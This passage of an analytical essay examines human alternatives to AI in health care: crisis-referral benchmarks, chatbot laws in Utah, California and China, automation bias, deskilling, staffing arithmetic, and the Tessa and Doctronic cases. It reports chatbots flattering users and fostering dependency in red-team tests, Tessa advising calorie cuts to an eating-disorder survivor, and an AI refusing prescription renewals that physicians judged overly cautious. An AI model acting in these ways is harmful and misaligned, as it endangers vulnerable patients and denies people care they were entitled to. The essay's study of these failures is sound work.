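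In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every requirement for recognizing the crisis, it still left out at least one step that clinicians had specified for getting help, such as naming a particular crisis service. Most of the replies that omitted a step did offer some way to reach a person. In about 6.4% of the fully recognized crises, the model's final reply offered no route to human help, and in about 1.9% the model never offered one. Even the best model omitted a step in 15.9% of the crises it recognized.

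Models also scored lower in conversations with several turns (68.5%) than in single exchanges (74.2%), and the researchers could not establish why. The difference matters because people often mention suicidal thoughts only after talking about other things for a while.

A chatbot's answers also depend on how people reach the model. In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, put 30 questions about suicide to five well-known models, 100 times each. They used both the companies' own apps and the application programming interfaces (APIs) that other developers use to build products. The models directly answered questions that clinicians had rated very high risk 4.6% of the time in the apps and 24.8% of the time through the APIs. For high-risk questions, the figures were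 48.4% and 80.1%.

A startup's therapy app could therefore be less safe than the well-known chatbot it runs on, unless the startup adds its own protections. The test used no added instructions, so most real products probably fall between the two results. It also did not measure referrals, so a refusal with no helpline number counted as avoiding a direct answer, even though it would not direct a suicidal user to help.

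### Crisis protocols in Utah, California and China

If Jonas, the imaginary patient whose therapy app has no clinicians, types that he wants to die, what the company must do next depends on where he lives.

Utah's chatbot law may not specifically require a supplier to hand a patient over to a person. The binding rules in Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* cover privacy, advertising and disclosure, and none of them requires a crisis protocol. A supplier needs one only if it wants the optional legal defense. Its safety policy must then include procedures to respond "in real time" to an acute risk of physical harm, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, but an automated message could arguably count as a real-time response.

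California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also known as SB 243, does impose a duty. A company may not operate a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. If Jonas's app counts as a companion chatbot, he will see a number on the screen. This design leaves the most to him, because the company doesn't have to check whether he calls.

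From July 2027, companies must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these notices they issued. The reports may contain only that figure and descriptions of the protocols, so they will not show how many users called the helpline.

A draft Chinese regulation from December 2025 on AI that imitates human personalities would have required a person to take over the conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm. Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this requirement striking and logistically complicated, and cited the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a chat the user thought was private could make things worse.

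The final version, in force since July 15, 2026, drops the takeover requirement. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) explains that companies must instead take "necessary intervention measures" and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The newsletter lists the takeover among the requirements that would have been hard to implement at scale. Violations that endanger life and health and cause harm can bring fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules cover only services that offer continuing emotional interaction, so a chatbot that just answers factual questions is exempt.

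In China, then, someone would contact Jonas's brother or partner, who might reach him faster than any clinician. But a relative isn't qualified to provide his care, and for some users the emergency contact is part of the problem. A Sona user was also uneasy about giving emergency contacts' numbers to a clinician who had called unexpectedly.

Daum's objection is a good reason to warn users in advance, but a weak reason to drop human takeover. Sona's interviewees were surprised to hear from a clinician but mostly glad. However, the clinician called or messaged them after the chat rather than joining it, and nobody interviewed the people who never responded. A company could ask users, "Can I bring in a counselor now?" and take over without permission only when there is immediate danger.

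### Obstacles on the way to a person

A clinic can formally offer a human alternative but make it very hard to use. The option to speak to a nurse might come at the end of a long menu, or only after the AI has finished its questions. The clinic's waiting-time figures may not include this delay. For example, the 988 Lifeline measures waits only from the point when callers have chosen a service from the menu, according to SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*. A clinic that measured waits the same way could report very short ones even if patients hung up while still in the menu.

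Repeated persuasion is harder to regulate because a single offer of help can be useful. If Tomas asks for a nurse at midnight, he may want to know that the agent can answer his question now and that the nurse starts at eight. By the third offer, the agent is obstructing him. China's rules require companies to end the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and prohibit them from using further conversation to stop the user from leaving. Health care needs a similar rule for patients who ask for a person, because closing the app doesn't get them a nurse.

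A chatbot may also make people reluctant to leave even if no one designed it to. Rein and colleagues collected 20 conversations of roughly 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one model misbehave. The testers recorded excessive agreement with the user in 15 conversations and emotional dependency in 10.

A patient who has been speaking Polish with an AI system may ask for a person and find that no nurse on duty speaks Polish. The patient can then no longer explain what is wrong, so the hospital needs to book an interpreter as part of the handover. The 988 crisis line has a Spanish option in its opening menu, but a caller who speaks neither English nor Spanish needs another way to get help. *DistressBench* covers only English, so its scores don't measure how well models refer people in other languages.

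Many deaf patients cannot use a telephone line, and a voice menu that moves on after a few seconds can shut out someone who speaks slowly. A text line solves part of this if people answer it. The GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that between July 2022 and September 2025, texts to 988 rose by about 260% and calls by about 87%. The share of calls answered increased over that period, but the shares of texts and chats answered went up and down.

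Patients can also lose their place in the queue. If Tomas spends 20 minutes with the AI and then joins the back of the line for a nurse, he waits longer than someone who refused the AI at the start. Patients who learn this will refuse the AI immediately, even when it could have helped them. Counting everyone's wait from first contact would remove the penalty.

### What to measure

A deployer already has most of the data it needs to find these problems, but the easiest figures to collect can be misleading.

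| Measure | How to count it | A misleading substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests completed | Patients who talked to a qualified person, out of all who asked | Referral notices shown |
| Median time to a person | From the first request, including people nobody has reached yet | Average wait of those who got an answer |
| Patients who had to repeat their history | Ask patients afterwards | Summaries sent |
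| Missed danger signs | Clinicians read a random sample of conversations without alerts | Accuracy on a test set |
| Time without a responsible person | From the alert until a named clinician accepts the case | Alerts delivered |

Measured waiting times can change completely depending on who is counted. 988 Lifeline's *July 26 988 In State Monthly Report* (2026) defines average speed to answer using answered contacts only, so anyone who gives up is not counted. Sona's 11-minute average measures how soon clinicians first tried to make contact. In both phases, more than half of the people with alerts were never reached, so there is no median time to reach a person, however quickly clinicians reached the rest.

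Deployers should also break the figures down by hour, language, disability and channel, because a good overall average can hide a service that doesn't work for deaf patients or on Sundays. Inspectors can check some of this without the deployer's data. For example, they could call at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, ask in Polish for a nurse, and time how long one takes to answer.

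## The person's competence, authority and time

An inspector who calls a clinic at 2 a.m. and reaches a nurse knows only that the handover works. Whether the nurse can help depends on her qualifications, the information she can see, the decisions she may make and how many other patients are waiting. Tomas, the imaginary patient whose hospital uses a voice agent to prepare people for dialysis, has a question about his blood thinner. A receptionist can't answer it, and a psychiatrist might struggle to. He needs someone who could have prepared him for dialysis without the voice agent.

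That person needs Tomas's full record, including his medications and recent blood results, because a summary of the call contains only what the AI picked up. She also has to be free to doubt the record and ask Tomas what he is actually taking.

### A fresh assessment or an approval

A nurse can approve a plan that the AI wrote faster than she can ask Tomas about his medicines and decide for herself what he should stop taking. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of AMIE, Google's AI system for diagnostic conversations, on 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. The AI took each patient's history without giving any individual advice, then drafted a clinical note and a message with a diagnosis and plan. A primary care physician read these alongside the transcript, edited them if necessary, and either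 sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

The physicians sent the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Reviewing a case took them about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But their edits left the diagnosis no better in 93.3% of cases, including 21.7% in which the edits made it worse. Expert evaluators thought that in most cases the physicians had not edited the notes appropriately.

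A physician who only approves the AI's work also depends on the questions the AI asked. Each case had ten warning symptoms that a good history should cover, and the AI covered 64.2% of them. The reviewer couldn't learn about the rest from the transcript. But two groups of clinicians who took histories under the same rules covered only 40.0% and 51.7%, so a person who takes a new history won't necessarily do better. These clinicians weren't used to interviewing patients by text without giving advice, and Vedadi and colleagues think the study probably underestimates them.

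Adding a doctor may not make the AI's diagnosis more accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a trial from this year by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Physicians made better diagnoses with AI in both arrangements than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

If a patient asks for a person because the AI seems to have misunderstood her, she needs a judgment that doesn't start from the AI's answer. The clinician could talk to her and write down a view before reading the AI's, then explain any difference. That takes as long as an ordinary consultation, so a clinic with only enough staff to quickly approve the AI's answers can't offer it to everyone who asks.

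### Automation bias in recent trials

The main reason to hide the AI's answer at first is automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. Half of the physicians received suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest, a gap of 14 points after adjustment.

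All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial had no untrained group. The trial therefore shows that training didn't fully protect these physicians, but not whether it helped.

Bad advice is harder to resist when it seems to have a source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answers with citations and let them revise their own. The AI's answers helped overall, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

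In 48 of the 736 decisions, though, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought a citation supported the AI, and in two of the 25 where they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. But every physician had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, so forming a view first is not a complete safeguard.

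In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), effects were smaller among expert pathologists, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI support (about 7%), they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 the AI's estimate led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

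*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the most reassuring result, from a randomized trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. They adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment in 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). The AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so its errors misled the pathologists about a tenth of the time. In the Pakistan trial, by contrast, half of the suggestions in the treatment group contained errors. Trials with planted errors show that AI can mislead clinicians, but they overstate how often this will happen with an accurate system.

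AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader caught 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The test set contained an unusually high number of AI errors, but a nurse may similarly examine Marta, the imaginary emergency patient, less carefully after seeing that an AI system rated her low-urgency.

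A second person's approval won't necessarily solve this. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert. If Marta's nurse accepts the AI's rating and a doctor then accepts the nurse's, two people have approved the rating without either assessing Marta independently.

### Clinicians reviewing AI-drafted messages

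According to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 19% of physicians use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, up from 9% in 2024. So far, clinicians seem to think before sending these drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians in several live pilots used only 12% to 20% of the drafts, although the share later rose to 36% in one pilot. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* adds that clinicians nearly always edited the drafts they used.

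Use was higher in a Dutch hospital study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, in which 100 clinicians started from the AI's draft for 58% of 919 messages. But they kept more than a tenth of the AI's text in only 227 messages, about a quarter of the total, so most patients got a reply written largely by a person.

Careful editing uses up most of the time that an AI draft saves. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply at NYU, which reviewing and editing might cancel out. *AI drafts for patient portal replies*, which covers a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, suggests that drafts can even add editing work.

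In a simulation that Hu and colleagues reviewed, GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Current models are much better than GPT-4. But better drafts give clinicians less reason to read closely, so the remaining errors may be more likely to reach patients.

That seems to be happening with other clinical documents. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI at least weekly for documents such as discharge letters. These users said they checked an average of 70% of the AI's output line by line. Those who trusted AI more checked less, though 64% of users had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

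Omissions are especially hard to catch. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) explains that a busy clinician has to think beyond the patient's question to notice what a draft leaves out. In the earlier potassium example, a nurse who checked each sentence of the draft would approve it. She would notice the missing blood pressure drug only by opening the medication list and asking what else could raise potassium, as she would if she were writing the reply herself.

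A thorough review can work, but it takes time. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, cites a study in which human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a separate simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, editing 30 notes would take more than two hours.

### Skill without the AI

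Clinicians who regularly work with AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish colonoscopy centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Counting only colonoscopies done without AI, they compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. They measured the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

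Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This is a fall of six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. If AI caused the fall, the doctors missed adenomas in roughly one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one.

But the study was observational, so the AI may not have been the cause. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, especially if doctors chose which patients to examine with AI. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for some differences between the groups, but they could not rule out seasonal changes or other trends. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a February 2026 comment, also urges caution about the result.

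The main later reply, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill among 13 Norwegian doctors followed through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The study counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, a less established measure than adenoma detection.

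| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last periods. The trial could have missed a modest decline because several of the inexperienced doctors did few procedures in the last period. They had also gained more than a year of experience by then, which may have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline.

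Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors' situation is closer to that of staff at a clinic that offers a human alternative, who use AI for most patients and work without it for the few who ask. The Norwegian trial is more relevant to a hospital that withdraws its AI permanently.

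In both countries, doctors using AI still performed the whole procedure and looked at the screen themselves. Staff whose hospital has handed an entire task to AI get no such practice, so we can't learn from these studies how quickly their skills would fade.

In the American Medical Association survey of 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, 88% were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. Concern was greater among those with less than ten years in practice. The survey didn't measure whether physicians had actually lost skills, and the 88% may overstate how worried they are because it includes those who were only mildly concerned.

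Clinics could audit how well their staff work without AI. Sánchez suggests this but says researchers still need to test it. Clinicians also get practice working without AI each time a patient asks for a person. If a clinic spreads these requests among its staff instead of sending them all to one nurse, more people will be ready when the AI fails.

### Authority to disagree with the AI

Competence is of little use to a patient if the clinician is afraid to act on it. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes mock consultations about diabetes and childbirth, in which NHS clinicians used a simulated AI tool and actors played the patients. Both groups worried about what would happen if the clinician and the AI disagreed, and all of them expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened.

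Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians who act as the final check on AI may become "liability sinks", taking the blame for choices that developers and others made. Sánchez describes how a clinician could be held liable for misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, or for ignoring available information after rejecting correct advice. In England, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

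Software can make agreeing with an AI feel safer than it is. If Tomas's nurse can accept the AI's plan with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, she will probably accept it when she is busy. Sánchez endorses a proposal that clinicians record their reasons for both accepting and rejecting advice. That would remove the shortcut but add paperwork to every case, so it makes more sense for high-stakes decisions than for routine refills.

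The nurse should also have the authority to change Tomas's plan, order a blood test or book an appointment without asking a manager to overrule the software. Vedadi and colleagues describe how, at the telehealth company Alan Health, a general practitioner must rate each of a chatbot's replies within 15 minutes and can edit them or take over the conversation. Taking over lets the doctor replace the AI as well as correct it, provided the doctor has time to carry on the conversation.

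### An illustrative waiting line

Even a small shortage of staff can make the human option very slow. Take an imaginary clinic with 1,000 contacts a week, most of which its AI handles, and enough staff to complete 160. If requests for a person arrive at random and join one line, the average time from request to completion, in weeks, is:

1 / (capacity − requests)

With 150 requests a week, the average wait is 1/(160 − 150) of a week, or 0.7 days. With 158 requests, it is half a week, or 3.5 days. Eight more requests out of 1,000 contacts make the wait five times as long, because staff who are almost always busy have no slack to catch up after a bad day.

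Now suppose the AI fails for a week and all 1,000 contacts need a person. Staff complete 160, which leaves a backlog of 840. When the AI returns, a clinic with 150 requests a week can handle only ten extra contacts a week, so clearing the backlog takes 84 weeks.

| Requests for a person each week | Spare capacity | Average time to completion | Time to clear a backlog of 840 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
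| 100 | 60 | 0.1 days | 14 weeks |
| 150 | 10 | 0.7 days | 84 weeks |
| 155 | 5 | 1.4 days | 168 weeks |
| 158 | 2 | 3.5 days | 420 weeks |

The formula assumes that the staff work like a single fast server, seven days a week, and take patients in order. It also assumes that the time each case takes varies randomly, demand stays steady and nobody gives up waiting. If every case took the same time, the average waits would roughly halve, to 0.4 days at 150 requests and 1.8 days at 158. If patients gave up, the line would be shorter, but only because some people had gone without care. Some waits would be much longer than the average. Under the formula's original assumptions, about one patient in 20 would wait more than ten days at 158 requests.

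The backlog figure assumes that everyone left over from the outage still needs a person. If the 85% who don't normally ask for one went back to the AI, only 126 patients would remain, and the clinic could see them in about 13 weeks. But some patients can't safely wait even for the AI to return, so the clinic would have to find the urgent cases during the outage.

Surge staffing changes the result most. To clear all 840 contacts in four weeks, the clinic would need staff for 360 a week instead of 160. Extra staff are most useful during the outage, when they can prevent a backlog, but they need logins, access to records and recent practice at the task. Clinics that share an AI supplier may lose service on the same day and compete for the same temporary nurses.

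A manager with a growing line could save time by having staff approve the AI's work instead of assessing patients afresh. If approval takes 40% less time, as in the AMIE study, staff who could complete 160 consultations could approve about 267 cases. This would clear the line but remove the human alternative, and the clinic's waiting-time figures would show only the improvement.

### Who pays for the person

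Many people use AI because they can't afford a professional. West Health and Gallup surveyed 5,660 US adults in late 2025 and asked those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days why. Among users earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% said they had been unable to pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. A right to ask for a person doesn't help people who can't pay for a visit if the price stays the same.

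Clinics may not spend the time AI saves on human care. *Doctors disagree on whether AI's time savings will reach patients* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports on a November panel where Haider Warraich, a cardiologist at the US research agency ARPA-H, questioned whether doctors would spend the saved time with patients. "What is the incentive for that?" he asked. Carolyn Jasik of Verily Health was more hopeful about the doctor-patient relationship, but blamed the way insurers and others pay for care. She expected a two-tier system in which some patients buy extra time.

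The argument for a surcharge is that a person costs more than software, and patients who are happy with the AI shouldn't have to subsidize those who aren't. This is somewhat persuasive when a patient simply prefers a person, but not at all when the AI has failed or can't handle the case, because the patient would be paying for the clinic's faulty service. A clinic can't easily tell these patients apart, since someone who says "I'd rather talk to a nurse" may have noticed that the AI misunderstood her.

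A surcharge also selects patients by income instead of need. A wealthy patient who slightly prefers a person would barely notice a $40 fee, but the same fee could stop a poor patient with a serious problem from asking for one. For poor patients, a surcharge defeats the right. Calling the price difference a discount for using the AI doesn't help a patient who can afford only the AI.

The cost is much easier to bear when it is spread over all the clinic's contacts. If each contact with a person costs the imaginary clinic $40, staff for 160 contacts cost $6,400 a week. That is $6.40 for each of the clinic's 1,000 contacts, which insurers or the health service could include in what they pay for AI care.

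A deployer that has replaced staff with AI should pay for the human option, because it has the savings and chose the change. Warraich's question suggests that few deployers will volunteer, so insurers and public health services would have to write the human option into their contracts. A small clinic that introduces AI to offer something it never had, such as advice at night, may have no savings to draw on. Public funds or insurance would then have to pay, or the clinic could limit its AI to problems that can wait until morning.

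A longer wait for a human doesn't always defeat the right, since no nurse can answer in seconds as software does. Whether it does depends on how long the patient can safely wait. A delay of 3.5 days is tolerable for someone with two weeks of blood pressure tablets left, but too long for Marta, whose stomach pain could be a ruptured appendix. Waiting can also cost money, particularly for people who lose pay when they take time off for a callback that may come at any hour.

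Clinics should therefore set a maximum wait for each level of urgency and see patients in order of urgency. They also need to add staff before the line gets long. The imaginary clinic would have to do this at around 150 requests a week, when the average wait is still less than a day and the service appears to be keeping up.

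## How a human alternative changes the risk of deploying AI

A human alternative makes an AI service safer when patients notice the AI's mistakes and reach someone who can correct them. It can also make care more dangerous if patients choose clinicians who are wrong more often than the AI. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these two effects combine.

### A model of 1,000 patients

Suppose an AI system treats 1,000 patients and makes a serious error with 2% of them. If nobody can reach a person, 20 patients come to harm. Now the clinic adds a human alternative. Of the 20 patients, 30% notice that something is wrong, 80% of those reach a person in time, and the person puts things right for 90% of those. The share of errors caught is:

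0.30 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 21.6%

This spares about 4.3 patients and leaves 15.7 harmed.

Some patients will also choose a person from the start. Suppose 150 do, and the clinicians who treat them make serious errors with 3%, which harms 4.5 patients. The AI makes 17 errors among the other 850 patients, and 13.3 of those go uncorrected. The total harmed is 17.8, still fewer than 20. But if the clinicians err with 6% of their patients, the total is 22.3, and the human alternative has increased the harm. It reduces harm only if the clinicians' error rate is below about 4.4%.

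| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Harmed by AI | Harmed by clinicians | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI only | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| AI, with a person available after an error | 15.7 | 0 | 15.7 |
| Same, but 150 choose a person first, who errs with 3% | 13.3 | 4.5 | 17.8 |
| Same, but the person errs with about 4.4% | 13.3 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Same, but the person errs with 6% | 13.3 | 9.0 | 22.3 |

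In the table, the safest arrangement is for all patients to start with the AI and some to leave after an error. Letting patients choose a clinician from the start increases harm even when clinicians err with only 3% of patients, because the AI with a route to correction harms just 1.6%. Patients may still be entitled to that choice on grounds of autonomy, but a clinic can't defend it as a safety measure unless its clinicians err with 1.6% of patients or fewer.

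The break-even point also falls as more patients choose a person. If 500 did so instead of 150, clinicians would have to err with no more than 2.4% of them to keep the total below 20.

### Errors that patients can't see

In the model, most uncaught errors are missed because patients don't notice them. If every patient who noticed an error reached a person in time, the share caught would rise only from 21.6% to 27%. If twice as many patients noticed, it would rise to 43.2%. However good the phone lines and nurses are, the clinic can't correct more than six of the 20 errors at the patient's request, because the other 14 patients never ask.

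Patients have no way to notice many errors. Tomas, the imaginary dialysis patient, would probably object if the voice agent got the name of his blood thinner wrong, but he couldn't object if it overlooked a blood result he had never seen. Similarly, if the software misses a woman's cancer, she gets the same all-clear letter as a healthy woman.

Almost none of these errors are caught, so the break-even point drops to the AI's error rate. When patients switch to a less accurate clinician, expected harm then rises, with almost no corrected errors to offset it. Screening is the clearest example and has the best evidence.

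### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

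Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally rare. A program that went back to human-only reading would therefore miss about 67 more of every 1,000 cancers.

According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused any trouble, and finding those raises the detection rate without helping anyone. Detection of invasive cancers was also higher in the AI group, so harmless cancers probably don't explain the whole difference.

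The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings is a better guide to harm. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI. The trial established that AI support was not much worse on this measure, and it may well have been better. The expected loss is small for one woman who opts out, but it could be large if a national program sent everyone back to human-only reading, which would also give radiologists about 1.8 times as much reading to do.

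A radiologist also read every mammogram in the AI group, so a woman who wants a doctor in charge gives up nothing there. Only women who want no AI at all give something up. That could change if screening programs drop the radiologist. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists.

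### Microsoft's simulated patients

The gap was far wider in a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes how Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

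On the typical cases, the physicians were wrong about 2.7 times as often as the AI. If the same ratio applied to serious errors in the model, clinicians would make them with 5.3% of patients, above the break-even point of 4.4%.

There are good reasons to doubt that these figures would apply to real care. A wrong diagnosis in a simulation wouldn't necessarily mean a serious injury in practice, since a doctor who is unsure can treat the symptoms and see the patient again next week. Simulated patients also don't mumble, forget to mention a drug or turn up with nothing wrong. Journals publish hard cases because the diagnosis was unusual, which puts generalists at a disadvantage because they sensibly expect common illnesses. The figures also don't cover physicians who use AI, and a patient who asks for a person might get one of them.

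Doctors' organizations have made a similar objection to other research. In September, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* that AI alone is likely to be better at the cognitive parts of medicine than physicians with or without AI. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replied that some of the studies Emanuel and Khosla relied on were simulations.

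Whyte's members have a stake in the answer, but he is right about the weakness. Still, I doubt the gap would disappear in real clinics, because the mammography trial involved real women and AI support did better there too, though by much less.

### Tessa and the closed helpline

In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, closed the helpline it had run for more than 20 years. NPR reported that the helpline's staff had just voted to unionize, and that NEDA blamed the closure on long waits and the legal risk of having volunteers deal with people in crisis. NEDA planned to direct people to resources that included a chatbot called Tessa, though it denied that Tessa was a replacement.

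Researchers had designed Tessa to prevent eating disorders, not to treat them. It took users through scripted exercises about body image. In a trial of 700 at-risk women, those who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

In late May, days before the helpline was due to close, the activist Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa and published its advice. The chatbot had encouraged her to lose one to two pounds a week, cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day and weigh herself weekly. Maxwell had recovered from an eating disorder and recognized this as the kind of advice that worsens one. NEDA took Tessa offline almost immediately but still closed the helpline.

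After the researchers tested the software, Cass, the company that ran it, added generative AI in an upgrade. NEDA's chief executive said nobody had consulted the charity, while Cass said its contract allowed the change.

An open helpline might not have exposed Tessa's bad advice much sooner, even though the case is usually described as one of replacing people with a chatbot. NEDA did remove the human service that callers could have fallen back on, but someone with an eating disorder may want to hear that she should eat less, and so have no reason to complain. NEDA said that about 2,500 people had used Tessa before Maxwell did and that it had seen nothing similar. In the model's terms, the share who noticed was tiny. A clinician who asked the upgraded chatbot a few questions about dieting would probably have found the problem in an afternoon.

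The helpline would have mattered more afterwards. When NEDA withdrew Tessa, it had nobody of its own to take over.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot with Doctronic has far more checks. Since January, state residents have been able to renew about 190 drugs through the company's AI for $4. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or label. The AI looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks them about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

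The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three ways for a case to reach a physician. The AI must refer complicated or contradictory cases, a pharmacist can query any renewal, and patients can ask for a physician's review at any point, an option the screen must present clearly.

The agreement promises these patients access to ordinary care "without barriers" but doesn't set a price for it. Doctronic's usual video visits with a physician cost $39. When the system can't identify a person or read their label, the AI only apologizes and gives them an email address for technical support.

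Under the agreement, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to the pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. They then review 5% to 10% each month. The first stage became stricter in practice. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the company needed 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes and hadn't reached that number. Fierce Healthcare describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases, so that stage may have become looser.

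In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician then reviewed the cases the first had not approved. At least one of the two physicians accepted 97% of the AI's renewal recommendations.

This method could only make the AI look better. Nobody reviewed the 91% a second time, though another physician might have found mistakes there that the first had missed. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that the AI had collected.

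Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relays the latest figures from an October report by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER, which obtained the company's data. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. It isn't clear how many of the other requests went to a doctor, failed a check or were abandoned.

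In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. If those 13 came from the 600 or so completed renewals, the rate was just over 2%. In the first stage, physicians reviewed renewals before they were issued, so a flagged renewal may not have harmed anyone. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events, but even no harm in 600 renewals would be compatible with harm to one patient in 200.

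### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

Patients can more easily act on an AI's mistaken refusals than on its mistaken approvals. In the Utah results, the AI declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those, or about 9% of all requests. A patient whose renewal the AI refuses knows immediately and can ask for a doctor, but one whose renewal it wrongly approves gets her pills and has no reason to ask.

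Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a needless delay. But unless the AI also gets better at telling which cases to approve, it would wrongly approve more of them, and patients can't see those mistakes as they can see a delay.

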